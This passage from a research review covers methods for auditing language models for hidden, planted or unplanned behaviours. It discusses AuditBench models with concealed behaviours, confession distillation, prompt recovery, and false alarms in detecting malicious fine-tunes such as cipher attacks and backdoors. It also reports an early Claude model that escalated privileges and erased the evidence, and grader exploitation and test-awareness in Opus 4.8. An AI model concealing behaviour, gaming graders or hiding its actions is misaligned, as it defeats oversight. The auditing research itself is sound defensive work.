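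They then tried the method without control models by training each of the five altered models on examples of all five behaviours. Four of them learned their own behaviour almost fully with 5% of the weights, but not the other behaviours. The exception was the model that leaves long tasks unfinished. None of the five models learned that behaviour well with 5% of the weights.

The test on AuditBench used seven models made from Qwen3-14B with the recipe that was hardest to audit in the Llama versions. The training examples in this test were related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For Contextual Optimism, they showed a model endorsing something despite evidence against it. All seven models learned these examples faster than the unaltered Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter's weights were trainable. However, Kane and colleagues had selected models that displayed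 their behaviours clearly, and the unaltered model had not gone through any of AuditBench's training. Harmless fine-tuning on similar conversations might have produced part of the difference, and a control with that training would have shown how much.

The method also picked out two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes expresses distress late in a conversation, learned to do so more readily than two models that don't. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The comparison between behaviours is imperfect because developers train models specifically not to recommend drugs, which could also slow learning.

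An auditor using this method has to suspect the right kind of behaviour and provide examples of it, whereas the AuditBench agent starts with no such information. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger. A positive result for Contextual Optimism would suggest that the model is prone to unjustified praise, but not that it gives this praise to Anthropic researchers. Kane and colleagues didn't measure how often the method raises false alarms or compare it with other auditing tools.

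### Questioning a student instead

Distillation for incrimination, which Prasanna and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the audited model unchanged and trains another model on its answers. The audited model (the teacher) answers ordinary chat questions, and the original Llama 3.3 70B (the student) learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to its 20 most likely tokens at each step. The auditor then questions the student. The method relies on subliminal learning and works if the student learns about the hidden behaviour faster than it learns to conceal it.

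Prasanna and colleagues tried it on the 14 document-trained AuditBench models with the weaker secrecy training. They asked teachers and students the same 50 questions under three system prompts that urged openness increasingly strongly. The teachers confessed in about 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The students' figures come from whichever point in training produced the most confessions. This favours the students, but the researchers found that their conclusion didn't depend on it.

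The judge that counted these confessions was told which behaviour to look for. In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read three random answers without being told the behaviour. With the most insistent prompt, it identified at least the right topic 78% of the time from a student's answers and 38% of the time from a teacher's. The gap narrowed when it read more answers.

Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a harmless teacher to check whether training on another model's answers could itself make a student falsely confess to hidden behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the student's rate of false confessions never exceeded 1.5%. For self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, the rate reached 16.5%, partly because Llama tends to give such answers under pressure even without the training.

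The students might instead have learned from answers in which the teacher openly showed its behaviour. To check, the researchers removed every answer that a language model had marked as an example of the behaviour, and the confession rates did not change significantly. The model that becomes more cheerful during a conversation provides further evidence. Each training question had only one reply, so the data could not show cheerfulness increasing over a conversation. The student still described this behaviour in over 80% of answers under the most insistent prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

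The method's results depend heavily on which model is the student. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same data, only 18% of its answers under that prompt contained a confession, a lower rate than the teachers' own. A large student from the previous Llama version, which shares the teacher's initial training, did almost as well as the original model. An auditor therefore needs a student closely related to the audited model and, for the full effect, the audited model's token probabilities.

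It also worked poorly on teachers with the stronger secrecy training, raising confessions only from 0.3% to 7%. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that these teachers contain less information about their own behaviour, although the teachers may instead pass on their secrecy more effectively. When the researchers gave the models openings that invited a confession, natural language autoencoders named the behaviour in 32–41% of cases for models with the weaker secrecy training, but only 5–6% for those with the stronger training. If the stronger training removes this information instead of just suppressing it, that could also explain why interpretability tools stopped helping on the same kind of model in AuditBench.

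## How much does a recovered prompt or description prove?

In most tests so far, researchers knew the planted behaviour and could mark an auditor's answer right or wrong. With a real model, nobody has a known correct answer to check against. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model, and a search on its training data returns the prompt "You always agree with the customer." The prompt is easy to understand, but the auditor still has to work out what it is evidence for.

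### Four claims an auditor could make

The auditor might use the recovered prompt to support any of these claims:

1. The training data carry this signal.
2. The original model always agrees with the customer when it is given this prompt.
3. The fine-tuned model always agrees with the customer.
4. The prompt explains why the fine-tuned model does so.

The auditor can support the claim about the data by checking that the prompt predicts responses not used in the search better than a default prompt does. Hu and colleagues ran this check on 500 held-out examples from the animal data, and SALVE's prompts did better than the default. But one model may be able to use a signal that another can't. The ciphered data, for example, yielded almost only generic prompts unless the model had learned the cipher.

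The auditor can easily test the claim about the original model by running the prompt on it. SALVE's animal prompts also passed this test, but GBDA's garbled strings failed it despite fitting the data well. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt produces the behaviour the auditor cares about.

Neither test involves the fine-tuned model, which may not have learned what the data could teach, as happened with the Llama models trained on animal data. To support a claim about the fine-tuned model, the auditor has to test that model or use a method whose output depends on it. Kutsyk and Zieliński's self-report adapter is one such method, since it seldom reported a switch to French until the model had learned to switch.

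Claims about why a model behaves as it does are the hardest to support, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. For example, three prompts might all make Llama praise a weak plan from an Anthropic researcher. One tells it to praise whatever Anthropic researchers show it, the second tells it that Anthropic's research is always excellent, and the third tells it to please anyone who might retrain it. The auditor can separate these explanations by testing cases where each would lead to a different answer. If a university student shows the model a weak plan written at Anthropic, only the second prompt should make it praise the plan.

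A prompt that predicts every answer correctly might still not describe what happens inside the fine-tuned model. Removing a suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour changes gives better evidence, as Blank and colleagues did with one direction in the activations of a student model that preferred cats. An auditor with the training data could instead remove the suspicious examples and retrain the model.

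### Checks on a recovered prompt

Several checks make a recovered prompt more valuable as evidence. The table shows how far Hu and colleagues carried out each one for SALVE.

| Check | Mistake it guards against | Done for SALVE? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare its fit with a default prompt's on held-out data | The prompt suits only the examples used in the search | Yes, for animal preferences |
| Repeat the search on random data | The model would have written similar text anyway | Yes, for preference pairs, with a related control for ciphers |
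| Repeat the search from different random starts | One run invented the content | Yes, three to five runs per dataset in the main tests |
| Have someone who doesn't know the trait read the prompt | The reader sees what they expect to see | Yes, with language models as readers |
| Run the prompt and compare the result with the fine-tuned model on new inputs | The prompt describes the data but not the model | Partly, for questions about favourite animals |
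| Measure false alarms on clean models | Ordinary fine-tuning looks suspicious | No, apart from the random-data control |

Held-out data matter because the search selects the candidates that score best, and a candidate can score well by chance. In each round, SALVE compares up to 64 candidates on the same 256 examples. Suppose all 64 added a useless sentence, and chance alone shifted each one's measured loss by a typical amount of 0.01. The best of them would still appear to lower the loss by about 0.02, but that improvement would vanish on new examples.

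The control on random data shows what a model tends to write when there is no trait to find. On random preference pairs, two of the three prompts from OLMo 3 began "You are DeepSeek R1", which is another company's model. None of the other four models mentioned DeepSeek on the same pairs, so the name probably came from OLMo. Without the control, an auditor who saw the name when testing a suspicious dataset might have concluded that the data taught the model a false identity. In a comparable control, Kutsyk and Zieliński swapped the direction associated with the behaviour for a random one, and their adapter no longer reported the behaviour.

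Repeated runs can disagree completely. On the sycophancy data, 10 of SALVE's 15 prompts led to a correct guess at least 60% of the time, and the other five almost never did. An auditor who accepted only findings that two out of three runs agreed on would have found sycophancy with three of the five models and missed it with Llama and Qwen. Agreement is stronger evidence when different models produce similar prompts from the same data than when every run uses the same model, because runs of one model share its tendencies, as the DeepSeek prompts show.

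Instructions can bias even a blind reader towards finding something. Claude Sonnet 5 had to list the five behaviours that fine-tuning had most likely instilled, and its instructions did not offer "nothing unusual" as an answer. This is fair for measuring whether a prompt contains the right clue, but an auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find should also let the reader answer "nothing".

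### Testing a description by using it

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a simple way to test a description, which they call plug-in evaluation. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's vector, so that "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word produced, for example, flattery or a single sentence. They then asked Gemma what the word meant, replaced the word with Gemma's description and measured

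share of the gap closed = (score with description − normal score) / (target score − normal score)

The target score comes from the training examples. Across seven behaviours, long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the new words themselves closed 92%. The results ranged from 32% for overusing the word "like" to 127% for giving wrong answers.

A description can pass this test and still mislead a reader. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on deliberately incorrect answers, but Gemma described it as causing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with truncated sentences and missing words. A model that followed this description would give bad answers, but someone reading it would look for broken text instead of false statements.

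An auditor should therefore compare more than one score, for example by giving the same new inputs to the original model, the original model with the recovered prompt, and the fine-tuned model. For Contextual Optimism, the inputs could be 100 weak plans, each presented once by an Anthropic researcher and once by a researcher from elsewhere. If the recovered prompt were "Praise every plan", the prompted model would praise every plan in both cases, while the fine-tuned model would praise only those presented by the Anthropic researcher, which would show that the prompt left out the trigger, the researcher's affiliation with Anthropic.

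### Interpreting odd details

One of OLMo 3's three prompts for the sycophancy data includes both "I will only compliment you" and "I'm very judgmental about carbs". The blind reader correctly guessed sycophancy from this prompt every time. The other two prompts were also about being nice or supportive, but neither mentioned carbohydrates. The three runs therefore support a conclusion about flattery but give no reason to investigate the model's views on carbohydrates.

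Some of Qwen's prompts contain Chinese. One prompt recovered from the evil data mentions spreading misery and gives the model a name that includes the Chinese for "lich king", a villain from fantasy games. Qwen also wrote some Chinese when the search used random pairs, while the other models' prompts for the evil data were not in Chinese. The Chinese therefore comes from the model that wrote the prompt, while the part about spreading misery reflects the data. An auditor shouldn't expect the fine-tuned model to use that name or to answer in Chinese.

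The auditor could also delete the doubtful sentence and measure the loss again on held-out data. If the loss stays the same, the sentence adds nothing to the fit and the auditor can ignore it. If the loss rises, the sentence does improve the fit, but perhaps not because of its ordinary meaning. The remark about carbohydrates, for example, might just make the model's style more chatty.

Hewitt and colleagues found words that have unexpected effects on models, which they call machine-only synonyms. Gemma, for example, listed "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. The evil twins on the research page *Intriguing properties of language models* pose a similar problem, but they are gibberish,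 so a reader knows not to take them literally. The effect of "lack" is easier to misread because it is an ordinary word.

### False alarms on harmless models

A method that finds something suspicious in every model is useless, however accurately it describes altered ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measured false alarms on many more clean models than most auditing studies use. Its method tests for data poisoning that makes a model insert particular content whenever it does a particular task, such as mentioning Guatemala in every poem. It finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the fine-tuned and original models' token probabilities differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

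The method flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another 48, depending on the run. Most of these false alarms came from words the models had learned to use during harmless fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to turn data into sentences used "record" in almost every answer.

Two changes to the method made false alarms far more common. Without the comparison with the original model's answers, the word search flagged at least one task on 28 of the 30 clean models. When Sun and colleagues kept that comparison but searched all 141 tasks instead of the top three, the method flagged 21 of the 30. An auditor who runs many searches and looks for anything alarming in the results faces the same problem, because each result is another chance for a false alarm.

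Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when hidden behaviours are rare. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, provide figures that show this. They built an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It investigates a fine-tuning job before the company releases the model to the customer, and can:

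- read individual training examples, or a summary of the whole dataset;
- send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or with changes such as adding a suspected trigger;
- write and run code, for instance to encode a request in a cipher.

The agent then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the company chooses the score that counts as an alarm.

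Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times. The malicious ones included two cipher attacks, a backdoor and a model trained on lists of numbers from a harmful teacher model. With every tool available and an alarm threshold of 9, the agent caught the malicious fine-tunes in 56.2% of audits and raised false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones.

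Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 1 in 100 is malicious. The agent would raise an alarm on about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 36% of its alarms would be true. It would clear about 9,845 jobs, of which 44, or 0.4%, would be malicious. In general, if b is the share of jobs that are malicious, s the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

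share of alarms that are true = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

| Malicious jobs | Alarms that are true | Cleared jobs that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.04% |

The agent is the same in every row, but a company that blocked customers based only on an alarm would be right most of the time in the first case and wrong 19 times out of 20 in the last.

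The 1% figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. At that rate, if 1 job in 100 is malicious, only about 10% of alarms would be true. The audits aren't independent, because they cover only five harmless models. If the agent usually flagged some common type of harmless fine-tune, such as one on legal advice, tests on five models could easily miss it. Egler and colleagues also tried nine combinations of tools and set the threshold using the same audits. A threshold strict enough to avoid the single false alarm would have reduced detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

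Some high scores for harmless models were reasonable. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The customer had done nothing malicious, but the company might still want to know about these failures. The false-positive rate depends on whether the agent is looking for malicious intent or for any loss of safety.

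A recovered prompt could help the company judge which alarms are correct. Suppose that, among jobs that set off an alarm, a search returns openly harmful instructions ten times as often for malicious jobs as for harmless ones. If the search returns such instructions for a particular job, the chance that the job is malicious rises from 36% to 85%. But the company would have to run the search on many ordinary customer datasets before relying on such a figure. Hu and colleagues' random control used only one dataset, of 25,000 preference pairs, and one dataset is far too few to estimate the ratio.

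### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is stronger evidence against a hidden trait if the search usually succeeds when there is one. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden trait, and that the search never reports a trait that isn't there. SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs with prompted teachers. At that success rate, a failed run would lower the chance of a hidden trait from 50% to 9%. With steered teachers, SALVE succeeded in 22 of 108 runs, and a failed run would lower the chance only to 44%. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know which success rate applies.

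Repeating the search may not help if a generic prompt fits the data better than one that names the trait, as often happened with steered teachers. A prompt that captures only the strongest effect in the data can also be correct and still leave out a rare behaviour.

The search may also not have covered the hidden behaviour. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of 141 tasks and repeated their audit of 108 poisoned models, the method classified 100 of them as clean, compared with 51 when the task was on the list. The method also did poorly on weak attacks, identifying the right task in only 11 of the 55 models where the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of answers.

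### Is the text more than a lead?

An auditor can always use a recovered prompt as a lead for what to test next. A good lead helps because undirected tests often miss hidden behaviour. When Egler and colleagues' agent could only question the two models, it caught 1.4% of the malicious fine-tunes at a 1% false-positive rate. When it also had the training data, it could learn a cipher from a few examples, encode a harmful request and see that only the fine-tuned model complied. Its compliance is direct evidence about the fine-tuned model, which a description of the data could not provide.

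Recovered text can sometimes support a decision without further tests. A developer choosing whether to train on a dataset has no fine-tuned model to test, and a trial run can miss a trait. If several searches on the data return prompts about causing suffering, and searches on comparable data don't, the developer has good reason to leave that dataset out. If that decision is wrong, the developer loses only some training data. SALVE also has an advantage over questioning the fine-tuned model, because a model that has learned to conceal information can't affect the search.

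The evidence is even stronger when the developer uses the prompt itself instead of fine-tuning, as Biddulph and Carroll did. When they deleted the instructions to cheat, the model cheated less, so those instructions were part of the cause. A prompt recovered from fine-tuning data is weaker evidence, because the fine-tuned model runs on its changed weights and may have learned things the prompt leaves out.

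Acting on the recovered text alone is much harder to justify when the decision affects someone else. Gemma, for example, produced refusal prompts from harmful ciphered data. A company that blocked fine-tuning jobs because of prompts like these might also block customers who were honestly training their models to refuse harmful requests.

An auditor can also be right that a model is dangerous but wrong about why. Of the eight attacks, Egler and colleagues' agent least often detected the one based on number lists. When the agent did detect it, the reason was often that the instruction to give "only the numbers" looked like an attempt to get around the model's safety training. The agent used the phrase to draw out harmful answers, so it was right that the model was dangerous. But the model had learned the harmful trait from the numbers, so a company that deleted the phrase and kept the numbers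 could train the same trait into its next model.

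## Do these methods work on behaviours nobody planted?

Most models in these tests received one planted behaviour and little other fine-tuning, which may make them easier to audit than real products. Narrow training leaves traces that tools can detect even on unrelated text, but Minder and colleagues found few or none after broad chat training. Many planted behaviours also appear in conversations where they shouldn't.

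A lot of real fine-tuning is narrow too. A company that adapts an open model for customer support might train it only on support conversations, which should leave a strong trace, but that trace may not lead the auditor to the problem. When researchers train a model to recommend risky investments, the training data is about the behaviour the auditor needs to find. In the support model, the trace would probably consist of words about refunds and deliveries, which the auditor already expects. If the training also made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, those words wouldn't reveal it.

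### Models fine-tuned by strangers

Nobody has a record of the unplanned changes in a model, so researchers have to measure what changed before they can test whether a tool detects it. Yoshida and colleagues did this in August 2026, in the most direct test so far. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. All were LoRA-style adapters for Qwen3-14B or Gemma 3 12B, and the people who uploaded them had trained them for their own purposes. Some of these people may have wanted a model that refuses less, so some of the changes may have been deliberate.

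To find out what had changed, the researchers gave each model and its original 1,523 prompts from four public safety benchmarks. They sorted the prompts into 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with the harmful request. For each category,

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original

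If the original model averaged 1.3 on cyberattack prompts and the fine-tuned model averaged 2.3, the shift would be +1.0, and the fine-tuned model would be riskier in that category.

Yoshida and colleagues then trained introspection adapters to make the models report these shifts. In a standard adapter, the output of each adapted layer is

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where x is the layer's input, W₀x is what the original weights produce, Δh is what fine-tuning adds and BAx is what the introspection adapter adds. The last term depends only on x, so the introspection adapter can't directly process the fine-tuning's contribution in that layer. The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter gives it that contribution as a separate input:

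h = W₀x + B[A₁·LN(W₀x) ; A₂·LN(Δh)]

LN rescales each input to a standard size, and the semicolon means that the two results are joined end to end. Rescaling may help the adapter respond to a small change in a layer whose original output is much larger. When the researchers added the inputs together first, instead of keeping them separate, the adapter did much worse on new Qwen models and new categories. The method is easiest to use when the fine-tuning is still in a separate file. If the developer has merged it into the weights, the auditor needs the original weights to work out Δh.

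The table shows how often each method correctly reported whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same. "Most common answer" means always giving the most frequent answer in the training set. The classifier takes the fine-tuned model's activations as input.

| Test | Original model | Most common answer | Asking without an adapter | Classifier | Standard adapter | Delta-Aware adapter |
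|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 65% | 13% | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 54% | 29% | 51% | 53% | 61% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 44% | 27% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 45% | 23% | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48% | 22% | 45% | 47% | 56% |
| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51% | 32% | 47% | 44% | 52% |

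Asking the models directly was less accurate than guessing at random, which would be right a third of the time. The Delta-Aware adapter was much more accurate than direct questioning, but it had a smaller lead over always giving the most common answer. That lead was largest, at 23 and 16 points, on models used in the adapter's training. Auditors usually have a new model, and on new models the lead was 7 or 8 points in three of the four tests and 1 point in the fourth.

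In that fourth test, on new Gemma models and new categories, the Delta-Aware adapter probably gave the most common answer too often. Yoshida and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores for the three answers, so a method that neglects the rarer answers scores badly. On this measure, the Delta-Aware adapter scored 26.3, below both the standard adapter (36.7) and random guessing (31.3). Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the final test set, which also makes the results less certain.

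A developer could measure the same shifts by running the benchmark prompts, so the adapter is useful mainly as a first check that takes less compute. It can also describe a change in more detail. In a second test, the models wrote free-form reports, and a language model compared these with reference reports based on the actual answers. Adapters greatly improved the reports in every test, and the Delta-Aware adapter did best each time. But every question named the category of harm to report on. The experiment therefore shows that adapters can detect some unplanned changes, but not that they can find one when the auditor doesn't know which kind of harm to ask about.

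### Side effects of ordinary training data

Yoshida and colleagues measured changes without tracing them to particular training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced an unplanned behaviour in a released model, OLMo 3 7B, to one stage of its training. The researchers asked factual multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before that stage and 32% of the time after it.

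The stage used DPO on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. For nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the better answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse one. This is an easy way to teach quality, because the larger model usually writes better answers. But the larger model also gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO trains the student towards whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the student gave in 35% of the time. The rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better.

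They repeated the training with 15 different pairs of models writing the answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers alone had less than half the effect of DPO, so most of DPO's effect came from the contrast between the two models.

An auditor who read the data would have found no example of a model abandoning a correct answer to please the user. Only 4% of the conversations in the dataset have more than one turn, and an automated text search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, none of which shows the behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to the behaviour had little effect. Logit-Linear Selection, the method that picks pairs to teach a chosen trait, did not help find the worst examples either.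 Its selection made the student hardly more sycophantic than a random selection did. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. With only two writers, any consistent difference between them, such as length or formatting, helps predict which answer counts as better. The student can then learn that difference from the whole dataset, even if the developer wanted to teach only correctness or helpfulness. Using more writers seems to reduce the problem. The other large part of OLMo's data came from 23 models, and training on it alone produced less than half the increase of the full dataset.

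A prompt search such as SALVE might do better than reading examples one by one, because it adds up small effects over many pairs. Hu and colleagues recovered prompts about sycophancy from preference data, but they had selected those pairs to carry the trait. In OLMo's data, the writers probably differ most obviously in the quality of their answers. A prompt asking for clear and thorough answers might therefore fit the data better than one about giving in to users. Running SALVE on this data would be a good test, because nobody planted the behaviour and its cause is known.

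In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) offer many more possible tests. They used automated methods to produce 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but each teach one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many had the same effect on models of other sizes and families. In a trial with 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so an auditor who has the training data could start by asking a strong model what the data might teach.

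Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for data that would produce these side effects and favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so ordinary data may have fewer surprising effects. But unlike most model organisms, their datasets separate the subject of the training from the behaviour it produces. They also cite a real accident at Anthropic, in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after the model's release, and the discovery helped Anthropic improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8.

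### Anthropic's audits of its own models

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to audit several models before release. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of these descriptions leading to the cause of an unplanned behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions suggesting that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. It still did so when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't needed to trigger the switch.

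The descriptions led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. This evidence is convincing because anyone with the data can see the faulty examples, whether or not the autoencoder was right. The autoencoder helped to explain this behaviour but not to discover it, since anyone can see that a model has answered in the wrong language.

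A similar but more worrying case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, which added a possible motive to the actions already visible in the transcript. Auditors most need this kind of information, but a motive is much harder to check than a faulty training example.

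### A concern that the transcripts didn't show

Anthropic used an autoencoder to look for reasoning that Opus 4.8 never wrote down. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in May, describes the result as preliminary. The work began with an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy the grader (the program or model that scores its work) in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. For example, it sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would check. Anthropic worried that the model might care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

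To look for similar reasoning in the activations, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes. The autoencoder described the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and a Claude judge checked whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the activations showed signs of reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned. A further check found signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes. Some of the prompts in that 0.5% mentioned grading, so many of these cases may be harmless.

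The 5% figure is sensitive to small errors. If a single description was enough to count an episode, and the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of episodes would be flagged by mistake:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The true rate could also be higher, because 50 tokens are only a small part of a long episode. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the signs aren't artefacts of the autoencoder, but the company doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. Anthropic published the result as an indication that monitoring a model may require more than reading its written reasoning.

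Behavioural tests provided some reassurance, but nobody could confirm or dismiss the concern from the autoencoder results. Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than Opus 4.7 on most measures, and it never passed on flawed results uncritically in a test designed to catch this. However, no test looked specifically for a model gaming its training. Claude Mythos Preview pointed this out after Anthropic had it compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

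Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features with short labels. It chose features related to concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, then flagged training transcripts where one was unusually active. A Claude-based program filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most concerning ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour.

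In a separate exercise, Claude-based investigators started from transcripts already flagged as concerning and used several interpretability tools to look for mismatches between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. In one case, Opus 4.8 described an image that the user had never attached, while a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another, the model abandoned a correct claim because the user objected, the same kind of behaviour that Blank and colleagues measured in OLMo. A "not legitimate" feature became active when it did so, which suggests that Opus 4.8 may have represented its new answer as wrong, though the feature's label is only an interpretation.

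Like many behavioural tests, these searches were limited because people had to decide what to look for. The sparse autoencoder scan used a list of concepts written in advance, and the judge in the other scan looked only for graders. A natural language autoencoder can describe something nobody asked about, but nobody can read all its descriptions at this scale, so an unexpected behaviour could have appeared in them without being flagged.

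Looking inside a model is still useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic reduced Opus 4.8's internal signals of being tested by steering against three related directions. In 200 test scenarios, the steered model was moderately more likely to deceive, help with misuse and leave out important information. However, steering against unrelated directions had similar but smaller effects, and the steering also made the model's output worse. The experiment is therefore only tentative evidence that awareness of testing improves the model's behaviour.

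### Stronger models and outside reviewers

Published tests mostly use much weaker models than the ones these audits are meant to protect against. Yoshida and colleagues used models with 12 and 14 billion weights, and Blank and colleagues used student models with 7 and 8 billion. Even Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it, and stronger models have followed. The tests may also stop working as models improve. For example, Opus 4.8 can often report the facts about a text that Bazzani and Mossing used to test autoencoders on Qwen, so researchers would need harder facts to test a model that strong.

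Outsiders can't repeat most of this work on Claude, because they can't read its activations. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released are for open models. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.8 evaluations itself. Claude models also did much of the judging, so they may share blind spots with the model being audited.

Some outside reviewers see more than the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from advanced AI, received an unredacted risk report and other materials from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis could have improved some parts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*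 (2026). Reviewers can use documents to check a company's reasoning, but not to rerun an interpretability tool or try it on different conversations.
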